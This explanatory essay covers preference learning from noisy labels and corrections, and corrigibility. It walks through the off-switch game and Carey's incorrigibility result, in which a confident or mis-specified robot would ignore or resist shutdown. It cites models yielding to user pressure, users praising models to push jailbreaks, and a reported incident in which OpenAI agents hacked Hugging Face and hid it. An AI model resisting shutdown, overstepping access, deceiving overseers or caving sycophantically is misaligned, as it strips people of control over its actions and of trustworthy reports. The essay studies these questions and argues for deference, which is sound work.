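r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of the variances)

A low r² suggests that something outside the text affects people's choices. On Anthropic's data, the mean-and-deviation version gave 0.89 for the helpful half, 0.77 for the harmless half and 0.53 for the two together, although the model's input did not indicate that there were two halves. The other version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. A single r² therefore means little, but a drop after merging two datasets is informative.

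A developer can also make a model more cautious by ranking answers on a score near the bottom of their predicted range. When Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 1st percentile of the evenly spaced version, it ranked the harmful answer higher on 13.4% of jailbreaks, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy on helpfulness was two points lower. Ranking by the average of the same range would have raised the jailbreak figure to 32.1%, so the improvement came from using the low score.

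Caution can be the wrong response to disagreement. In the college-admissions example, a system that judged advice about the Pell Grant by the worst reaction it was likely to get would leave the advice out, as ordinary training does. In the manager's case, the system would probably write the safe middle version every week. A developer can use the range of likely reactions to notice that information about the audience is missing, but has to get that information elsewhere.

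### What labels alone can't reveal

All these methods try to separate what people want from the errors they make. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't determine this split. The paper describes a person as a reward function, which is what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. The result holds even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching her in more situations doesn't help.

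In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls against Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Her call is rational in both cases, even though the two goals are opposites.

Choosing the simplest explanation may not lead to the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible. For example, Alice might want nothing and call anyway, or her goal might be to do whatever she does. Reversing both the goal and the planning in any sensible explanation also produces one that predicts the same actions. It is about as simple as the original, because a program needs only a few extra instructions to reverse both. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue,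 without a formal proof, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones.

The same ambiguity affects preference labels. If raters choose A 78% of the time, they may prefer it 78% of the time with no labels flipped, 90% with 15% flipped, or 10% with 85% flipped. Robust DPO excludes the last possibility by assuming that the flip rate ε is below one half, which can't be confirmed from the labels.

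That assumption is reasonable for most rating tasks, but data can appear to violate it. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels for two simulated robotic-hand tasks contradicted the programmed reward 55% and 60% of the time. The paper treats this as label noise, but the raters may have wanted something that the reward didn't measure. A developer who reversed the labels would be assuming that the programmed reward was right.

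Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. People routinely judge what others want and often agree with each other, so they must share assumptions about what counts as a sensible goal or a mistake. A developer can build in similar assumptions, for example that raters usually choose what they prefer, or that an answer isn't better because it appears on the left.

Asking raters the same question twice can narrow the possibilities further. If 78% of raters firmly prefer A and nobody makes a mistake, their two answers will always match. If 90% firmly prefer A and 15% of labels are flipped by mistake, the answers will match about 75% of the time. But repeating questions can't distinguish mistakes from preferences that waver from moment to moment, because both look like random answers.

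Explanations can help. In the VariErr study, for example, raters rejected some of their own labels on review. But someone has to decide how far to trust the explanations too. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even trivial changes, such as the order of questions, affect how people assess their own values.

### Added errors and real inconsistency

Most of the large gains come from errors that researchers added themselves:

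| Method | Result with added errors or drift | Result on unaltered human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO | Matched training on clean labels at 40% flips | 2 to 5 points better than DPO |
| FA-DPO | Up to 37 points more accurate than the best rival | Not tested |
| RGPO | Not tested | 1 point worse to 3 points better than DPO |
| Non-stationary DPO | Up to about 20 points more accurate than the baselines | Not tested |

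Distributional preference learning falls in between, because people gave the labels but the researchers knew in advance that the dataset combined two goals.

A method that tolerates one type of added error may also fail to tolerate another. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models averaged 0.843 on a standard benchmark without added noise. The score fell to 0.757 when random labels replaced half of the training labels, but stayed between 0.808 and 0.846 at every level of a systematic shift. Perhaps the shift mostly changed how strongly one answer was preferred, and seldom changed which answer was preferred. An error that consistently favoured flattering answers could do much more damage.

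Deliberately adding errors has a major advantage, because researchers then know which labels are wrong. In real data, the test labels usually contain the same mistakes as the training labels, so a method can score well by learning the raters' shared biases. A better test would train on ordinary labels and measure accuracy only on comparisons where raters gave the same answer weeks later and still agreed with it on review. Random flips would be rare in that test set, although its comparisons would be easier than average and its labels would still contain any bias that the review didn't correct.

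## What should a deployed model do with a doubtful correction?

A deployed model often has to respond within seconds to one correction from one person, whereas a training method can average over thousands of labels. But the model can check a claim, reread the conversation or ask the person what she meant.

A deployed model has three decisions to make about a doubtful correction: whether to comply now, whether to believe the correction, and how widely and how long to apply it. If a manager presses stop while her assistant is emailing a summary, it should stop at once, but it has learned almost nothing about what she likes in a summary, so it has no preference to save. If she changes the project's start date to May and the signed contract says March, the assistant should point out the conflict before anyone relies on the new date. If she asks for British spelling, it can comply, accept that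 this is her preference, and use British spelling in everything it writes for her.

### Two instructions that conflict

Suppose a programmer's coding agent has a saved note from March to run all the tests before every commit (a recorded change in the project's history). In June she tells the agent to skip the tests and commit.

The agent should comply, because the project is hers, the commit stays on her own machine, and she can undo it. If she had asked the agent to release the untested code to customers, it would be worth confirming with her first.

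Whether the agent should believe her depends on what else she says. If she adds that the tests passed an hour ago, the agent can check the log. If the code has changed since the tests ran, she is probably mistaken about what they covered, and the agent can briefly tell her so and still make the commit.

The harder decision is what to do with the note from March. She may want an exception for this commit, or she may have dropped the rule. Suppose the mistakes cost her this much time:

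| What the agent does with the note | She wanted one exception | She has dropped the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | Nothing | 1 minute, to repeat herself next time |
| Asks her | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Deletes it | 60 minutes, to fix a bug that the tests would have caught | Nothing |

If p is the probability that she has dropped the rule, the average time lost is p minutes if the model keeps the note, 60(1 − p) minutes if it deletes the note, and 0.25 minutes if it asks. Keeping the note loses the least time when p is below 25%. Deleting it without asking loses the least time only when p is above 99.6%.

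Suppose p is 20% after her first request, so the agent keeps the note and doesn't ask. At the next commit she tells it to skip the tests again. Someone who has dropped the rule would say this every time, while someone who makes occasional exceptions might say it one time in ten. The odds that she has dropped the rule rise from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of 71%, which is high enough to justify taking 15 seconds of her time to ask.

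The agent should leave the rule in place and save a note that records the exception, its date and the reason she gave. If the agent instead saved a second note that says to skip the tests, it might choose arbitrarily between the two notes.

It also matters who wrote the rule. If it came from a file her whole team shares, she may be able to skip the tests for her own work but not remove the rule for her colleagues.

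### Learning from edits

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, by Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), provides some evidence on how widely to apply a correction. Their system, CIPHER, learns from a user's edits without changing the model's weights. After the user edits a document, a language model writes a short description of a preference that would explain the edits, such as "bullet points, brief". For each new document, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier ones, merges their descriptions and adds the result to the prompt. The user can read and correct the descriptions.

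The researchers tested CIPHER on summaries and emails, with 200 documents for each task. GPT-4 played a user whose preferences depended on the type of document. For example, this user wanted bullet points for Wikipedia pages, and a tweet with emojis for the abstract of a research paper. CIPHER never saw the type. The researchers counted how many tokens (words or parts of words) the user inserted, deleted or replaced:

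| Method | Editing, summaries | Editing, emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One general preference, learned early and then fixed | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One general preference, updated after every edit | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER (best version for each task) | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The user's true preference, supplied in advance | 6,573 | 1,851 |

On the summaries, applying one continually updated preference to everything was consistently worse than learning nothing. Applying one fixed preference was also worse, but that result is uncertain because it varied widely across three runs. On the emails, where the user's preferences for different types overlapped more, a single preference helped.

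CIPHER reduced editing by about a third on the summaries and by 73% on the emails, but the reduction on the summaries was only 37% of what knowing the true preference would have achieved. It often retrieved the wrong preference description. In the version that did best on summaries, the description it used was closest to the true preference for that type of document only 48% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

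The experiment favours narrow lessons because the researchers gave the simulated user conflicting preferences for different documents. A real user might want some things in every document, such as British spelling. The simulated user was also more dependable than a person, because it edited every text that missed its preference and left the others alone. CIPHER could therefore safely treat an unedited document as a sign that its current description of the user's preference was right. If a tired manager let a mediocre summary through, CIPHER would treat a mistaken description as correct.

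Gao, Taymanov and colleagues also had three people edit a small sample of summaries. The three left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preference. But the researchers had given them the preference to edit for, so this doesn't test how well CIPHER works with people who are unsure what they want.

### Complaints and praise in conversation

People also correct models in ordinary chat, by complaining, rephrasing a request or adding a detail they had left out. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied such feedback in two collections of real conversations: LMSYS, where people were mainly testing models, and WildChat, where they used a free GPT service for everyday tasks. More than half of the messages users sent later in a conversation contained feedback on an earlier answer, and praise was rare.

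Praise was also a poor guide to quality. Many of the LMSYS prompts that led to praise were jailbreak attempts, and users praised the model to encourage it to continue with a harmful task. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would reward these too, and training on approval can also produce sycophancy.

Complaints seem more promising, because they often contain the information that the model lacked. To test this, Liu and colleagues took prompts whose original answers had drawn a complaint and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, answer them again. In one version it saw only the original prompt. In the other it also saw the first answer and the complaint. They fine-tuned two small models on each set of answers and tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and on 500 longer and harder questions from WildBench. The table gives the change in score from including the complaint:

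| Conversations and model | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna-7B | +0.15 | −4.2 |
| LMSYS, Mistral-7B | −0.01 | −7.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna-7B | +0.48 | −4.6 |
| WildChat, Mistral-7B | +0.55 | −19.9 |

Models trained on answers written without the complaint scored 5.8 to 6.5 on MT-Bench and 28 to 52 on WildBench. Including the complaint mostly raised scores on MT-Bench's short questions but always lowered them on WildBench's hard ones.

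Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to look for unspoken wishes follows WildBench requests less closely because those requests are already clear. If so, the model is applying what it learned too broadly. When a user asks for a chart and then complains that the y-axis has no label, training on that complaint teaches the model to add something the first message didn't ask for. Labeling the y-axis is probably right for other users too, but giving everyone longer answers because one user found an answer too short probably isn't.

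Some of the "complaints" may not have been complaints. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in the conversations. In a test against conversations they had labelled by hand, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback.

Complaints may be more useful within the conversation where they occur. A reward model that took the complaint into account scored the original model's next answer above its first one in 58% of LMSYS cases and 74% of WildChat cases. But GPT-4o-mini's answer was no more likely to score higher when GPT-4o-mini was given the complaint (48%). A strong model may be able to infer what was wrong without the complaint, or the reward model may be bad at judging whether an answer deals with a complaint.

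### Corrections that may be false

A user is usually the best authority on her own preferences, despite the instability described earlier, but she has no such advantage when she makes a claim about the world or about what the model did.

| Correction | Where to find the answer | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| "That function no longer exists." | The library's code | Check before changing anything |
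| "You told me the tests passed." | The log | Look it up and tell her what it shows |
| "I prefer short functions." | Mostly the user herself | Take her word for it |
| "Stop." | Nowhere, because it isn't a claim | Stop |

Wu asked 15 AI judges to choose between two answers and explain their choice, then falsely told them they had chosen the other one. Nine of the models almost always objected, accepting the claim at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

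Some models relied on their written reasons to notice the error. When Wu had them first answer with only a letter and no explanation, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false claim rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Four of the 15 models became significantly more likely to accept it, while six still almost always rejected it. Some agents may therefore be easier to mislead about what they decided if their software condenses a long conversation and keeps a decision but loses the reasons for it.

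In the explicit-pressure condition, Wu correctly described the model's earlier choice, then said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model gave in 91.4% of the time. This figure covers 13 of the 15 models because a coding error had mixed the two conditions for the other two.

The 91.4% therefore measures how often the model gave way to a user's opinion about which of two answers was better, not how often it accepted a falsehood. People often disagree about such pairs. The human participants in Wu's choice-blindness experiment matched the dataset's labels only 56% of the time. A model that treats the user as equally competent could reasonably change its mind in many of these cases. But a user who always argues for the other side, as Wu's script did, provides no information about which answer is better. A model that almost always gives way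 will end up agreeing with her whatever it first thought.

The models Wu tested include GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and several from the Llama and Qwen families. Most are older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so the exact rates may be out of date. Wu also cites a 2025 finding by Kim and Khashabi that models are more likely to give way when an objection comes as part of a conversation. A possible remedy is to have a fresh copy of the model compare the two answers without knowing which one the user favours.

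The more often people object to right answers, the less an objection should move a model. Suppose a model is 90% sure of a fact, and users object to half of its wrong answers but only 5% of its right ones. After an objection, the odds that it was right are 9 × (0.05/0.5) = 0.9, a probability of about 47%, so even a confident model should check. If users object to 25% of right answers, the probability is still 82%. If a user repeats the objection more forcefully, the model shouldn't count that as a second piece of evidence unless the user gives a new reason, because the two messages aren't independent.

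### The off-switch game

Checking isn't always possible, and sometimes the model has to decide whether to let a person overrule it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this decision in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In their model, a robot is considering an action but isn't sure whether the human wants it. The robot can switch itself off, act without giving her a chance to object, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

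Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting immediately is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for approval from a person who never makes mistakes, she allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average.

Now suppose she makes the wrong decision at rate e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

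0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e

This is more than 4 only if e is below 0.3, which is the chance that the robot would be wrong if it acted alone. When the possible gain and loss are equal, waiting beats acting only if the person makes fewer mistakes than the robot would.

A robot that is surer of itself therefore tolerates fewer human errors. The table includes a person who errs 15% of the time, about the flip rate that would explain 75% retest agreement:

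| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting, no errors | Value of waiting, 15% errors | Waiting beats acting if errors are below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 30% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 7.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.4 | 1% |

The robot should wait for her if it is 70% sure, but at 90% it does better, on its own figures, by ignoring her. Later analyses reach similar conclusions in more general settings. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot has less reason to defer when it is confident about what the human wants and knows she is irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot never disables the switch when the human is fully rational, and that when she is less rational, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty isn't always enough, though. In the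 example above, a robot that is only 70% sure would still act alone if the person erred 40% of the time.

Too much uncertainty is also a problem, because a robot that always waits isn't much use. If each question takes one point's worth of the person's time, the robot should ask only when it is less than 90% sure, even if she never makes a mistake.

The result also depends on the stakes. If the bad outcome is worth −100 instead of −10, acting alone is worth −23 and waiting is worth 7 − 37e. The robot should then wait if she errs less than about 19% of the time, and do nothing if she errs more often. With stakes like these, a supervisor's unreliability is a reason for the robot to attempt less, but almost never a reason to act without her approval.

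Waiting also helps only if the person can notice what the robot has missed. If she approves whatever it recommends, waiting is worth 4, the same as acting. A programmer who approves a change after reading only the agent's own description of it may not add much protection.

### Should a robot obey mistaken orders?

The robot in the off-switch game makes one decision, but *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that receives a series of orders and can learn from them. The paper shows that when a person isn't perfectly rational, a robot that infers her underlying preferences can always do better than one that follows each order literally.

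Suppose someone wants the same thing every time but gives the wrong order 15% of the time. An obedient robot does what she wants 85% of the time. A robot that follows the majority of her last five orders does so about 97% of the time, if her mistakes are independent. To do this, it has to disobey her whenever her latest order differs from the majority.

But if she has good reason to change her mind, this robot will at first treat the change as a slip and overrule her next two orders before accepting it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that what people want can't be separated from the mistakes they make using behaviour alone, so the robot can't work out her error rate without making assumptions about her.

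The main objection is that the robot's estimate may be wrong. Suppose it is 90% sure that an action is good, but is right in only 60% of such cases, and the person errs 15% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 8 and waiting is worth 7.5, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 4.5. Calculating more carefully wouldn't help, because the robot would still start from the wrong probability.

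Milli and colleagues accept much of this. They found that a robot does worse when it is wrong about which features of the outcome matter to the person, or about how rational she is. They looked for ways a robot could detect such errors, and concluded that robots might decide intelligently when to obey but should err on the side of obedience. Carey (2018) pressed the objection further in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, with examples in which an error in the programmed reward function removes a robot's incentive to follow a shutdown command. A robot that weighs a shutdown command against its own goals is least likely to obey when those goals are wrong, which is when the command is most valuable.

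### Authority and evidence

In the off-switch game, the robot obeys because the person's decision is evidence about what she wants. Once the robot thinks it knows better, it no longer has that reason to obey. The alternative is to give her the authority to stop the robot whether or not she is right, and to consider separately what it can learn from being stopped.

A correction's authority often doesn't match its value as evidence. A stranger on a programming forum may have excellent evidence that a library is broken, but no authority over a company's coding agent. The project's owner may press stop because she misread the screen. The agent should stop immediately, even though her command is poor evidence that it was doing anything wrong, and it shouldn't save a note that she dislikes what it was doing.

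Microsoft released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models on September 14, 2026. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the draft would require a model never to resist correction or shutdown, and to count any violation of the code as a failure. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, linked the subject's urgency to a July incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the Hugging Face platform and sometimes tried to hide what they had done.

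Counting every violation as a failure changes the calculation in the off-switch game. If going around the person is worth at most zero, however well the action turns out, the 70% robot should wait as long as 7 − 10e is above zero, so it would tolerate an error rate of up to 70% instead of 30%. The rule also protects against overconfidence, because even a robot that is 99% sure gains nothing by acting alone. It works only if training teaches the model to treat every violation as a failure. Microsoft plans to use the finished code to guide development from 2027.

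Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, explains that under the draft, a model must not resist correction, modification or shutdown by "authorised people". It doesn't have to do whatever anyone tells it. The code ranks above users' preferences, and web pages or other outside content can't change its core rules. Users and companies that build on the models can't override certain prohibitions, such as those on assisting cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. If a model delegates work to other AI agents, those agents must obey shutdown instructions too.

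A model can also disagree with a correction without resisting it. It can let its owner stop it, change its instructions or retrain it, and still tell her that the function she says is missing is in the code. If models had to agree with every correction, the people in charge would lose a useful warning when they make a mistake.

A model has good reason to defer less when someone tells it to do something than when someone tells it to stop. Stopping usually causes some delay, while proceeding can hurt people who have no say in the conversation. Suppose the manager tells her assistant to leave her team's missed deadline out of the summary for her boss. She sincerely wants this, so there is no error to correct. The assistant can reasonably leave the missed deadline out of a list of highlights, but it shouldn't write that the team met every deadline. It also shouldn't save a general preference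 for leaving out bad news, because that could affect summaries she relies on.

Any limit on a model's obedience gives it grounds to refuse, and a model with bad values or a mistaken view of the facts will refuse at the wrong times. This is a real problem, but people can recover from it much more easily if the model only declines to act. If it wrongly refuses to write a summary, the manager can write it herself, and the developer can retrain the model. If the model is also allowed to block a shutdown or hide what it is doing, people may be unable to fix the mistake. Developers can therefore let a model decline some instructions without letting it resist being stopped.

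This rule is hardest to apply when stopping does harm. A coding agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database could leave some records in the old system and some in the new one. Letting the agent finish first would avoid this, but a malfunctioning agent could use that exception to keep going. It is safer to have the agent work from the start on a copy, or in small steps that the software can reverse, so that the owner can stop it at any moment, even by mistake, without losing data.
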